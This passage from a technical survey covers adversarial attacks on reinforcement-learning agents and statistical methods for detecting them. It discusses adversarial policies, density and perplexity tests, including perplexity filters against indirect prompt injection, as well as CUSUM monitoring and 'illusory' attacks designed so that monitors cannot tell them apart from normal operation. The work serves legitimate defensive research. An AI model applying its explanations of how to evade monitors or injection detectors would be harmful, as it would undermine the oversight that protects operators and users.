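- In *You Shall Not Pass*, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to prevent it.
- In *Sumo Humans*, two humanoids meet in a round arena, and a robot wins if it is still standing after the other has fallen.
- *Sumo Ants* is the same contest between four-legged robots.

Each robot observed the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. The victims had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. The adversaries trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as long. They could observe the victim's actions but not its weights.

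In *You Shall Not Pass*, the adversary won 86% of games, while the normal blocker won 47%. The adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. In *Sumo Humans*, where falling loses the game, the adversary knelt in the centre of the arena. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did.

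The attack did poorly in *Sumo Ants*. Gleave and colleagues suggest that an attacker needs to control many of the numbers the victim observes, and an opponent's joints supply 24 of these in *Sumo Humans* but only 15 in *Sumo Ants*. These counts fit their explanation, but the attack may also have done poorly because a four-legged robot is presumably harder to topple.

**The density test.** At each time step, the researchers joined the outputs of two layers of the victim's policy network, 64 numbers each, into one vector. They collected these vectors for 20,000 time steps against each opponent. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture to the activations from games against one normal opponent, and held back a second set from the same opponent as a check. They tried 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 components, with full and with diagonal covariance matrices, and chose 20 components with full matrices. For most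 victims, this setting gave both the best information criterion and the highest likelihood on held-out data, and it came second for the rest. The held-out set is important because the mixture has about 168,000 parameters and could have memorised its training data, in which case the held-out activations would also have looked improbable.

The adversary produced the least probable activations in the victim, but an opponent that moved at random produced activations that were only slightly more probable. The victim was also tested against normal opponents from separate training runs, which it had never met. Their activations were almost as probable as the held-out set, except in *Sumo Humans*, where they were as improbable as those from the random opponent. A low likelihood in *Sumo Humans* could therefore come from an adversary, a random opponent or an unfamiliar normal opponent.

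The reference also came from games against a single fully trained opponent. The victim played earlier, weaker opponents during training, and may have had activations then that were similar to those the adversary causes.

Gleave and colleagues also plotted the activations from 5,000 time steps per opponent using t-SNE, which arranges points on a flat map so that near neighbours stay close together. In *Kick and Defend*, the adversary, the random opponent and the normal opponent formed clearly separate groups, and the adversary's points were the most widely scattered. The separation agrees with the density test, but the scatter is weaker evidence because t-SNE does not reliably preserve the size of a group. The researchers also tried eight settings of the method's main parameter and kept the one that gave the clearest plot.

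**Opponents that were strange but not adversarial.** Random opponents and lifeless ones, which exerted no force, tested whether strangeness alone could beat the victims. Each won less than 1% of games in both sumo games and in *You Shall Not Pass*. In *Kick and Defend* they won as often as 30% to 50% of games, but the goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker fails to score, so some of these wins may be ordinary missed kicks. The researchers concluded that most victims cope with unfamiliar observations that an attacker has not optimised. This matters when judging whether a large shift indicates failure.

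To find out how the adversary was winning, Gleave and colleagues replaced the victim's view of its opponent with a fixed value, a typical starting position, without retraining the victim. In *You Shall Not Pass*, this masking made the victim worse against a normal blocker, which won 78% of games instead of 47%. Against the adversary, however, the masked victim won 99% of games. Masking did not change how much the adversary's body was in the way, so the adversary must have been winning by affecting what the victim observed.

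The masked victim's observations were also unusual, because the opponent appeared to stay at its starting position for the whole game, even if each single position was common. The victim still ran past the adversary almost every time.

**Adding the adversary to the training data.** The researchers then trained the *You Shall Not Pass* victim against its adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. A victim trained only against the adversary forgot how to play against normal opponents. Another, which met either the adversary or a normal opponent in each game, kept more of its skill, but the normal opponent's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%. New adversaries trained against these retrained victims won at least as often as the original had, using a different method: lying on the ground and tripping the runner. The extra training had made the original adversary's behavior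 familiar and stopped it from confusing the victims, but other weaknesses remained.

A later study, *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022), repeated the t-SNE plots in the same four games with a stronger attack, which won about 72% of *Sumo Humans* games, compared with 22% for Gleave and colleagues' method in the same test. Under this attack, the victim's activations fell in different regions than under earlier attacks. The paper gives this as a reason for the attack's success, but the plots can't show that the location of the activations caused the defeats.

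*SUB-PLAY* (2024) found a similar separation in games where several predators chase prey. The adversaries controlled the prey and saw only part of the game. The predators' performance fell to between 52% and 59% of its normal level on average, depending on how the researchers restricted the adversaries' view. These two studies support the finding that adversaries produce unusual activations, but their plots do not show likelihoods, so they do not test the ordering found with the mixture model.

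*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) offers the same explanation for Go, as a conjecture. One adversary tricked a Go program into passing too early. When the program played without looking ahead, it passed and lost in 247 of 250 games. Its estimate of the outcome just before the end had a mean squared error of 49,742, compared with 3.18 for the adversary's estimate. The researchers suspect that these games were very different from anything in the program's self-play. When a hand-written rule stopped the program from passing prematurely, the adversary lost all 1,600 test games. This confirms that the adversary had been winning through premature passes, but it doesn't show that the positions were improbable.

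### Why likelihood can mislead

Better models would not remove all the difficulties with likelihood. Some arise even if the researcher knows the reference distribution exactly.

**The point with the highest probability density may be one that never occurs.** For 100 independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the log-density at a point is a constant minus half its squared distance from the centre. A typical sample has a squared distance of about 100, so the log-density is about 50 nats higher at the centre, which makes the density higher by a factor of roughly $5 \times 10^{21}$. Yet nearly all samples lie between 8 and 12 units from the centre, because there is so little volume near it. If a network's activations had this distribution, an input that set every activation to its average would have a higher density than any real game position, even though nothing like it had ever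 occurred.

Nalisnick and colleagues responded with a *typicality test*, which Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, explain and then criticise. A batch of $N$ inputs passes if its average log-likelihood is close to the reference average, on either side:

$$\left| H(P) + \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(x_n) \right| \le \epsilon$$

The test can catch the attacker who always shows the robot "clear". The average log-likelihood is then −0.11 instead of −0.33, so the test raises an alarm for any $\epsilon$ below the gap of 0.22. The batch has to be large, though, because a single "clear" reading has the same gap and is ordinary. A batch of 100 "clear" readings would occur by chance only about once in 38,000 batches, but over those 100 readings the robot would have driven into about ten blocked paths. MATCHED passes the test as often as unattacked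 readings do, whatever the batch size.

**The scores depend on how one writes down the data.** Suppose a pixel's brightness $x$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 everywhere, so no brightness is more normal than another. If a camera stores the square of the brightness instead, the density becomes $1/(2x)$. A dark pixel with $x = 0.1$ now has a density of 5, and a bright one with $x = 0.9$ has a density of 0.56. The scene has not changed, but the bright pixel now looks less normal. In general, for an invertible change of format $f$,

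$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x) \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|^{-1}$$

The density rises where $f$ squeezes points together and falls where it spreads them out. If $f$ is linear, such as a switch from metres to centimetres, it multiplies every density by the same factor and does not change how the points rank by density. A nonlinear $f$ can change that ranking.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that the reordering can be arbitrarily drastic. Under mild conditions, for almost any choice of positive scores for the points, there is an invertible change of format that makes each point's density equal its score. In two or more dimensions, such a change can even swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The swap also changes the results of a typicality test on those single points.

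They also give an example with pixel values. In an image that is almost entirely near-black, about one pixel in a thousand is white. A person would see the white pixels as the obvious anomalies, but each has the same density as a near-black pixel, because the near-black pixels are spread over a thousand times as many colours. Density scoring flags only a few pixels of one particular dark grey, which a person would barely notice.

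A victim's actions depend on its activations, which is a better reason than convenience for computing densities from them, but it still leaves a choice of which values to record. Many networks pass each unit's value through an invertible function such as the hyperbolic tangent. The values before and after this step contain the same information, but ranking the victim's observations by density can give different orders depending on which values are used.

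When the possible readings can be listed, relabelling them doesn't change their probabilities, but the researcher still decides which readings count as the same. In the sensor example, REPAINT scores −∞ if the researcher records colour and −0.33 if not.

**Generative models can assign high likelihoods to foreign images.** Le Lan and Dinh recount that Nalisnick and colleagues, among others, trained models on the CIFAR-10 photographs and then scored SVHN, a set of pictures of house numbers. The likelihoods did not identify the house numbers as foreign. The models may have learned the density badly. But even a perfect model can give foreign images a high average likelihood if those images vary little, because the average negative log-likelihood is the sum of the images' entropy and their KL divergence from the model.

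The dispute depends partly on whether the distributions of photographs and house numbers overlap. If they do not, a perfect model of the photographs would give the house numbers zero density, so any failure to detect them must come from a bad fit. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the images makes every picture possible under both distributions, so a perfect model could fail too.

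A *likelihood ratio* avoids the dependence on format. It compares the reference density with a second, "background" density that describes what anomalies might look like:

$$\frac{p(x)}{p_{\mathrm{background}}(x)}$$

A change of format multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. But the researcher has to guess the background. If the researcher guesses SWAP for the robot, a "clear" reading has a ratio of 9 and a "blocked" reading has a ratio of 1/9, so the robot could detect SWAP after a few readings. If the attacker uses MATCHED instead, these ratios occur exactly as often as they do without an attack. With MATCHED as the background, every ratio is 1. Scoring by density alone also involves a guess, because it is equivalent to using a ratio with a uniform background in whichever format the researcher chose.

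### Text likelihood and language-model agents

Companies increasingly use reinforcement learning to train language models as agents that read email, search the web and operate software. An attacker can plant instructions in an email or web page that the agent later retrieves, a method called *indirect prompt injection*. The planted text is really there, so the agent's observation is accurate, as it was when Gleave and colleagues' runner saw an opponent lying on the ground.

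A language model predicts each *token* (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it, so it provides a likelihood for any text. The usual score is *perplexity*:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left( -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}) \right)$$

Low perplexity means the model assigns the text high probability. The reference distribution is mostly the text the model was pretrained on. Reinforcement learning usually trains the model only on the tokens it generates, not on the emails and pages it retrieves. Perplexity therefore indicates whether a passage resembles text in general, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent encountered such passages during reinforcement learning.

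In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a perplexity filter on emails retrieved by Gemini 1.5, by now an old model. The filter worked well against an automated attack that produces strings of unreadable tokens. It caught 75% of these emails with no false alarms on one version of the model, and 68% with a false-alarm rate of 1% on another. Averaging over a whole email can hide a short burst of nonsense, so they also scored the text in windows. Windows of 20 tokens worked best, catching 81% with no false alarms. However, the filter did poorly against injected instructions in readable language. Shi and colleagues also warn that harmless text containing code, web links or mathematics can have high perplexity and set off false alarms.

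A sentence asking the reader to forward a document is ordinary English whether a colleague or an attacker wrote it, and its probability as text doesn't depend on whether the user wants the document forwarded. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) tested poisoned documents rather than injected instructions, and found that the perplexities of harmful and clean text overlapped heavily on two datasets. On a third, the harmful text was usually more predictable.

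These tests do not compare agents trained by reinforcement learning with other language models, so they can't show whether that training makes injected text easier or harder to detect. They do show that fluent text often escapes detection, unlike unreadable text.

Developers can instead train a classifier on examples of injections, but the classifier then has its own training distribution. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) found that a detector called PIGuard caught 95% of the injections in one benchmark and 2% in another, with the false-alarm rate set to 1% in both. PIGuard's training data included complete inputs from the first benchmark. At its default setting, it also gave the highest possible injection score to a harmless message confirming that a password had been updated.

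## How probable the transitions and whole trajectories are

A likelihood computed one observation at a time ignores the order of the observations. In most tasks the order carries a lot of information, because each state limits what can come next. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), which concerns an agent in a power system, points out that an altered observation has to be plausible given the previous one as well as by itself, or a simple plot over time could reveal the attack.

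The sensor robot makes only one decision, so its readings have no order. Suppose instead that it faces the same path at every step, that its choices don't affect the path, and that blockages last. A blocked path stays blocked at the next step with probability 0.9, and a clear one becomes blocked with probability 1/90. The path is then still blocked a tenth of the time. If an attacker applies MATCHED afresh at every step, the sensor still reads "blocked" one time in ten, but the sequence changes:

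| Change in reading | Probability without attack | Probability under MATCHED | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| clear → clear | 0.989 | 0.901 | −0.09 |
| clear → blocked | 0.011 | 0.099 | 2.19 |
| blocked → clear | 0.100 | 0.890 | 2.19 |
| blocked → blocked | 0.900 | 0.110 | −2.10 |

Real blockages last about ten steps on average, while false ones usually vanish after one. A monitor that checks pairs of readings can detect this difference.

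The likelihood of a whole trajectory extends this to any length. If each observation reveals the full state, the log-likelihood of a trajectory $\tau$ is a sum:

$$\log p(\tau) = \log p(o_0) + \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t) + \sum_t \log p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t)$$

The probability of a trajectory has three parts, which cover the starting observation, the victim's actions and the transitions. An observation attack doesn't change the victim's policy, so the probability of the actions given the observations is the same with or without the attack, and it cancels when a monitor compares the two cases. Once the monitor has the observations, unusual actions therefore add no evidence of an observation attack, and all the evidence comes from the starting observation and the transitions.

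### Predicting the next state

In practice, the monitor has to learn the transition probabilities. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, trained five neural networks on runs of a finished policy. Each network takes the current state and action and outputs a mean and a variance for every number in the next state. The networks start from different random weights and train on different resamples of the data, so their predictions tend to disagree where data are scarce.

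At each step, the detector draws 200 possible next states from each network, which makes 1,000 in all. It compares each of them with the state that actually followed and keeps the smallest mean squared error:

$$\mathrm{score}_t = \min_{b,k} \; \frac{1}{d} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left( \hat{s}^{(b,k)}_{t+1,i} - s_{t+1,i} \right)^2$$

Here $b$ indexes the networks, $k$ indexes the samples, and $d$ is the dimension of the state. If a cart moves to 1.30 metres and the nearest of the 1,000 predictions is 1.28, the score is 0.0004. Because the score is the minimum over all predictions, one good prediction is enough for a transition to count as normal. With enough samples, some prediction would land close to any outcome, but Haider and colleagues did not run into this problem with 200 samples per network.

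They also tried the likelihood of the new state under the predicted distributions. It did worse, because even tiny prediction errors make the likelihood fall sharply when the state has many dimensions. Disagreement among the networks did worse still, because the networks often made similar, confident mistakes on abnormal transitions.

A dynamics model largely avoids one problem with the density models from the previous section. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, each episode starts with a short movement into a stable position, which the cart and pole then hold. States from this opening movement are rare, so density models gave them higher anomaly scores than real but mild disturbances later on. The dynamics model's prediction error is also slightly higher during the opening movement, but the difference is much smaller because the movement, though rare, is not hard to predict.

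The detector still needs a threshold. The largest score on held-out normal runs worked reasonably well in three of the four tasks. It was too high to be useful in HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, because episodes there last 1,000 steps instead of 150 or 200 and so contain more chance peaks.

Haider and colleagues tested only tasks in which the agent observes the full state. An earlier detector, from *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021), uses a recurrent network. The network carries information forward from earlier steps, so it can in principle detect longer patterns.

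One-step scores are weakest at detecting small errors that persist. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a smudge on a robot's camera, which distorts many consecutive images in the same way. To isolate the problem, they added random noise to the agent's environment from the beginning, then midway through an episode made each noise value depend on an earlier one without changing the noise's overall size.

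In the simplest version, where the observation was pure noise, the dynamics model's predictions were no better than guesses. Each reading was about as far from the prediction as before, so no single score was unusual. A detector that could measure the correlation, because it examined ten steps at a time, raised an alarm after 20 to 28 steps on average.

### Adding up the evidence

Suppose the monitor knows the transition probabilities both without an attack, $P$, and with one, $P^{\phi}$. The *log-likelihood ratio* of a transition is

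$$z_t = \ln \frac{P^{\phi}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}{P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)}$$

The log-likelihood ratio is positive when the transition is more probable under attack than in normal operation. No other test detects more attacks at the same false alarm rate than one based on the running sum of these ratios. On average, the sum rises during an attack and falls in normal operation.

The monitor usually doesn't know when an attack might start. After a long normal period, a plain sum would have fallen so far that a new attack would need ages to bring it back up. The *CUSUM* rule (for "cumulative sum") solves this by never letting the total drop below zero:

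$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t), \qquad \text{alarm when } S_t \ge h$$

Raising $h$ by 1 makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer but delays detection only by a fixed amount. Setting $h = \ln T$ keeps the average time between false alarms at $T$ steps or more. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes his 1971 proof that CUSUM is close to the best possible rule when false alarms must be very rare.

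The last column of the table gives the ratios to add for the robot with lasting blockages. With one false alarm allowed per 1,000 steps, the threshold is 6.9. A "blocked" reading that appears and immediately disappears adds 4.4 to the sum, and each further "clear" reading subtracts 0.09. Two such "blocked" readings within about 20 steps therefore set off the alarm. MATCHED produces a false "blocked" reading every ten steps on average, so it will usually set off the alarm quickly.

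In practice, the defender doesn't know which attack to expect. A *generalised* likelihood ratio handles this by using, at each moment, the attack that makes the data so far most likely, but it needs more computation and a higher threshold. Nasvytis and colleagues instead replace $z_t$ in the CUSUM formula with an anomaly score $A_t$ minus its normal average $\bar{A}$.

This substitution is convenient, but the sum no longer tends to fall under normal conditions, because $A_t - \bar{A}$ then averages zero. The sum will therefore eventually cross any threshold by chance. The method works for episodes of limited length if the threshold is set on episodes of that length. Summing also doesn't help when the score carries no information. When Nasvytis and colleagues summed the dynamics model's scores in their pure-noise test, the 200-step episode ended without an alarm.

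*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a learned model's prediction errors typically rise late in a sequence, especially near its end or when objects touch, even if nothing is wrong. This trend can make a running sum of the errors falsely indicate an attack. Subtracting the average error at the same point in normal episodes, rather than one average for all points, would remove much of the trend.

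### The information rate and the delay

How quickly the sum rises under attack determines how long detection takes. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, built a definition of stealth on this. Their attacker replaces the victim's chosen actions. The victim sees the true states and knows which actions it chose, but not which actions the environment received. The *information rate* of such an attack is the expected KL divergence per step between the attacked and the normal transitions:

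$$I = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\left[ D_{KL}\big( P^{\phi}(\cdot \mid s,a) \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid s,a) \big) \right]$$

The average runs over the states that occur under attack and the actions the victim chooses there. If the monitor may raise one false alarm per $T$ steps, no rule can have a worst-case average delay much below

$$\frac{\ln T}{I}$$

when $T$ is very large, and CUSUM achieves this. At 0.01 nats per step and one false alarm per 1,000 steps, detection takes about $\ln(1000)/0.01$, or 690 steps.

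That figure is rough because the formula becomes accurate only as false alarms become extremely rare. For these numbers, the standard approximation for small changes gives a delay closer to 170 steps. A rate of 0.01 nats corresponds, for example, to Gaussian prediction errors whose mean has moved by 0.14 standard deviations, which is too small a shift to detect in a single step.

An alarm that tests each such error separately, at the same false alarm rate, would need about 630 steps on average. The gap widens quickly as the allowed false alarm rate falls. At one false alarm per million steps, CUSUM needs about 820 steps and the one-step alarm needs about 500,000.

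The attacker can also aim at the monitor's tolerance for false alarms. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, study an attacker who knows $T$ and weakens the attack as $T$ grows. They call the attacker covert if the delay grows in proportion to $T$ itself instead of its logarithm. If $T$ is 1,000 and the attacker keeps the rate down to 0.001 nats, the small-change approximation gives a delay of about 460 steps. The monitor then raises false alarms only about half as often as it would raise true ones, so an alarm means little. (The simple formula would give 6,900 steps here, which is plainly wrong, since even a false alarm arrives sooner than that.)

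Russo and Proutiere proposed the information rate because they thought the usual limits on attack size had little to do with detection. Changing a steering command by one degree is obvious in a simulator without noise, because the car ends up somewhere it could not otherwise be. On a gravel road, a larger change might pass as normal skidding. The divergence reflects this difference. It is infinite in the simulator, so an attack can go undetected only if the environment has some natural randomness.

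They tested the idea on an inventory problem, in which the victim orders stock without knowing future demand. Attacks with similar effects on the victim's reward differed in how long they took to detect. One that limited the information rate and chose its replacement actions partly at random took roughly three times as long to detect as one that only limited the size of the change. Random choice helps the attacker avoid detection because a mixture of several outcomes can resemble normal operation more closely than any one of them. For systems with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, they proved that the best Gaussian attack trades off harm and detectability better than the best deterministic one.

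The rate is an average, so individual runs can look much more or less suspicious than the average. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) also uses an average criterion, mainly to keep the mathematics manageable.

In Russo and Proutiere's setting, stealth limits the harm an attack can do. The victim records true states, and its reward depends only on these states and the actions it chooses, so an attack that leaves the distribution of these records unchanged also leaves the expected return unchanged. Otherwise, the loss of expected return is at most the range of possible returns times the total variation distance between normal and attacked records. Eight steps at 0.01 nats of KL divergence each add up to 0.08, so total variation is at most $\sqrt{0.08/2} = 0.2$, and the loss is at most a fifth of the range. By 200 steps the bound on total variation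 reaches 1, its maximum possible value, and no longer limits the loss.

### Observation attacks that change nothing the victim can see

This protection disappears when the attacker controls the observations, because the victim's records no longer describe the true states. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, consider an attacker who minimises the victim's expected return while keeping the observed trajectories close to normal:

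$$\min_{\nu} \; \mathbb{E}[G] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_{\nu}) \le \epsilon$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of the victim's observations and actions without an attack, and $\rho_{\nu}$ is their distribution under attack $\nu$. Any attack that solves this problem is called *$\epsilon$-illusory*, and an illusory attack is *perfect* if the divergence is exactly zero.

In the original one-step problem, MATCHED is such a zero-divergence attack. It leaves the frequencies of readings and actions unchanged. It also preserves the pairing between them, because the robot still responds to each reading in the same way. But the average return falls from 0.9 to −0.2.

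When the two distributions are identical, any test raises an alarm equally often with and without the attack. If its false-alarm rate is $\alpha$ and its rate of missed attacks is $\beta$, then

$$\alpha + \beta = 1$$

A test with 3% false alarms misses 97% of attacks, and a test that decides by coin toss has 50% false alarms and misses 50% of attacks. Franzmeyer and colleagues write that both error rates equal one half, which is true only of the second test.

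If $\epsilon$ is above zero, a test's errors on a single trajectory still sum to at least $1 - \sqrt{\epsilon/2}$. For $\epsilon = 0.02$ this is 0.9, so the best possible test is only slightly better than guessing. Divergence adds up over independent episodes, so only an attack with zero divergence can stay hidden indefinitely. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, the total reaches 1 nat after 50 attacked episodes, and the lower bound on the summed errors falls to 0.29.

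Franzmeyer and colleagues measure the divergence of normal from attacked trajectories, while Russo and Proutiere measure the divergence of attacked from normal. Suppose one attacked episode in 20 contains something impossible, such as a cart jumping through a wall, and the rest are exactly normal. Franzmeyer and colleagues' measure is only $-\ln 0.95 = 0.05$, while Russo and Proutiere's is infinite. The small value reflects that a single episode will probably not expose the attacker, and the infinite value reflects that one jump through a wall is proof of an attack.

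With lasting blockages, MATCHED is no longer a zero-divergence attack, because its false blockages are too short. An attacker who keeps track of past readings can fix this by showing the robot an imaginary path whose blockages begin and end with the normal probabilities but never overlap with real ones. At any step, an imaginary blockage has a 0.1 chance of ending, while a clear real path has only a 1/90 chance of becoming blocked, so the attacker can make the imaginary blockage end whenever a real one begins without changing either set of probabilities. The robot again averages −0.2 per step, and every sequence of readings is exactly as probable as it is without the attack.

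### Tests on four control tasks

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested their attacks on simulated tasks with up to 17 numbers in the state. These included CartPole and HalfCheetah, which appeared above, as well as Pendulum, where the agent swings a rod upright, and Hopper, where a one-legged robot moves forward. The victims had trained without attacks. The monitor was Haider and colleagues' dynamics model with a CUSUM rule, set to give false alarms in 3% of episodes. Each result comes from 200 episodes for each of five random seeds.

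Franzmeyer and colleagues compared the illusory attacks with two standard kinds. One trains the attacker by reinforcement learning and limits the size of its changes, following Zhang and colleagues' formal model. The other, which was possible only in CartPole, where the actions are discrete, searches for the smallest change that alters the victim's action. The size limit was 0.05 or 0.2 in scaled units.

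The zero-divergence attack relies on the starting states being spread symmetrically around a centre in all four tasks. The attacker reflects the true starting state through this centre and shows the victim the mirror image. From then on, the attacker feeds the victim's actions into a simulator and shows the victim the simulated states. In CartPole, the victim balances the simulated pole while the real one falls over. This attack didn't have to respect the limits of 0.05 and 0.2.

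The table gives the average return for each task, with the share of episodes flagged by the monitor in brackets. The standard attack and the $\epsilon$-illusory attack both have a size limit of 0.2.

| Task | No attack | Standard learned attack | $\epsilon$-illusory attack | Zero-divergence attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
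| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The monitor caught nearly all the standard attacks and hardly any illusory ones. At the smaller limit of 0.05, it caught 76% to 100% of the standard attacks, depending on the task, and at most 1.5% of the $\epsilon$-illusory ones.

Hiding made the attacks less harmful, since the standard learned attack did more damage than either illusory attack in every task. The difference was tiny in CartPole and large in Hopper, where the zero-divergence attack removed only 29% of the victim's return. That attack does not depend on the real robot after the first moment, so it does harm only if actions suited to the imaginary robot happen to be bad for the real one.

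For the zero-divergence attack, the monitor flagged about 3% of episodes, the same as without an attack, as the theory requires. For the $\epsilon$-illusory attack in HalfCheetah, it flagged none of the attacked episodes, although it should have flagged about 30 in 1,000 by chance if they had looked normal. The attacked observations must have been more predictable than normal ones. A monitor that also flagged unusually low scores might have detected them.

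A likely cause is how these attacks were trained to avoid detection. The exact divergence is very hard to compute because many true trajectories could produce the same observed one. Franzmeyer and colleagues derive an estimate whose average is an upper bound, so an attacker using it would tend to be more careful than necessary. In the four tasks, however, they used the squared distance between the observation shown and the one the dynamics predict, averaged over the last 50 steps. An attacker can score well on this measure by following the predictions closely, even if the whole distribution doesn't match. *CIVA* (2026), a later paper on agents that see images, describes a version of the illusory attack that similarly penalises each frame's distance from a predicted frame.

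These simulators also have no randomness once an episode has begun. A monitor with the exact equations could therefore flag any departure from them, however small, including any made by an $\epsilon$-illusory attack. The low detection rates for that attack come from monitoring with a learned model, which has errors of its own. Even a monitor with the exact equations would miss the zero-divergence attack, because its observations obey them.

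Ten graduate students watched short videos of CartPole and Pendulum and said whether each showed the same system as an introductory clip. They marked 81% of the videos with the standard learned attack as different, and 83% of those with the smallest-change attack. They marked 32% of the videos with the $\epsilon$-illusory attack as different, about the same as the 34% for videos without an attack.

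Each of these last two figures is based on about 120 judgements, so the study could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points. The large gap between standard and illusory attacks is much harder to explain by chance. The students were also suspicious of a third of the normal videos, and the CartPole clips were only ten frames long. People who knew the systems well, or could watch for longer, might do better.

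### What the attacker needs, and what can expose the attack

The attacks in these experiments relied on extensive access. Both attackers had the environment's transition function and could rewrite the whole observation at every step. The $\epsilon$-illusory attacker also trained against the victim for four million steps. The tasks were small, and none used camera images, which would make a consistent imaginary world much harder to show.

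Franzmeyer and colleagues also assume that the victim doesn't receive its true reward while in use. Many deployed agents don't, but an agent that does can use the reward to detect attacks that its observations don't show. The sensor robot never receives −10 without an attack. Under MATCHED it does so once in ten runs, and a single −10 proves that something is wrong. In Russo and Proutiere's main setting, the victim calculates its reward from the states and actions it has already recorded, so the reward adds no information. They note that a separately measured reward could be added to the record that the monitor tests.

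Even an inaccurate second sensor can help detect the attack without relying on crashes. Suppose the robot has another sensor that the attacker can't reach and that is wrong at random 10% of the time. The two sensors normally disagree in 10% of runs, but under MATCHED they disagree in 26%. Adding the second sensor raises the divergence between attacked and normal readings from zero to 0.21 nats per run. With one false alarm allowed per 1,000 runs, the simple formula gives a detection delay of about 33 runs, during which the robot would drive into about three blocked paths. If the attacker can also reach the second sensor, the divergence can return to zero.

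## Which states the agent visits

An attack can change which states the victim visits without leaving a trace in the victim's observations. In Franzmeyer and colleagues' zero-divergence attack on CartPole, the monitor received ordinary observations while the real pole fell over. Researchers can measure such a change by logging the simulator's true states and comparing how much time the victim spends in each state with and without the attack.

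### The share of time in each state

The *state-visitation distribution* gives each state its share of the agent's time, with later steps counting for less:

$$d(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. If the interaction ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, $d(s)$ is the probability that it ends with the agent in state $s$. The state-action version, $d(s,a)$, replaces $P(s_t = s)$ with $P(s_t = s, a_t = a)$, so it also includes what the agent does in each state.

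Xu, Li and Yu (2020) give a simple example in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*. An agent starts at a junction, takes one of two roads and stays on it forever. Each step earns +1 on the good road and −1 on the bad one. The agent takes the good road with probability 0.9. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, it spends 0.01 of its discounted time at the junction, 0.891 on the good road and 0.099 on the bad one.

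Suppose an attack lowers the agent's probability of taking the good road by 0.05, to 0.85. The agent's behaviour changes only at the junction, where it spends 1% of its time, so the average change in its action probabilities is 0.0005. But the total variation distance between the state-visitation distributions with and without the attack is 0.0495, 99 times larger, because a wrong turn affects every later step.

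Xu and colleagues prove that the growth can't exceed this factor:

$$d_{TV}(d, d') \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\big[ d_{TV}(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi'(\cdot \mid s)) \big]$$

The result comes from work on imitation learning, in which a program copies an expert. There, $\pi$ is the expert's policy and $\pi'$ is the copy's. The result also covers observation attacks on a victim without memory. Such a victim acts on $\nu(s)$ when the true state is $s$, so it visits each true state as often as an unattacked agent with the policy $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$ would.

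### How much reward a change in visits can cost

Visitation distributions come with a guarantee that likelihoods of observations lack. The average reward per step, weighted in the same way as the visits, is

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[G] = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

An attack that changes the visits from $d$ to $d'$ therefore changes the average reward by $\sum (d - d')\, r$. The differences $d - d'$ add up to zero, so subtracting the lowest possible reward from every $r$ leaves this sum the same. All the rewards then lie between 0 and the reward range. The worst case is that every visit the attack removes had the highest reward and every visit it adds has the lowest. The total probability it moves is the total variation distance, which gives

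$$(1-\gamma)\,\big|\mathbb{E}[G] - \mathbb{E}[G']\big| \le (r_{\max} - r_{\min})\; d_{TV}(d, d')$$

where both distributions cover state-action pairs. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) contains an early version of this bound, and Xu and colleagues state it for rewards between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, whose range is $2R_{\max}$.

At the junction, the distance between state-action visits is 0.05 and the rewards have a range of 2, so the average reward can fall by at most 0.1. It falls by 0.099, from 0.792 to 0.693, so the bound is nearly exact here. The return is 100 times the average reward, so it falls by 9.9.

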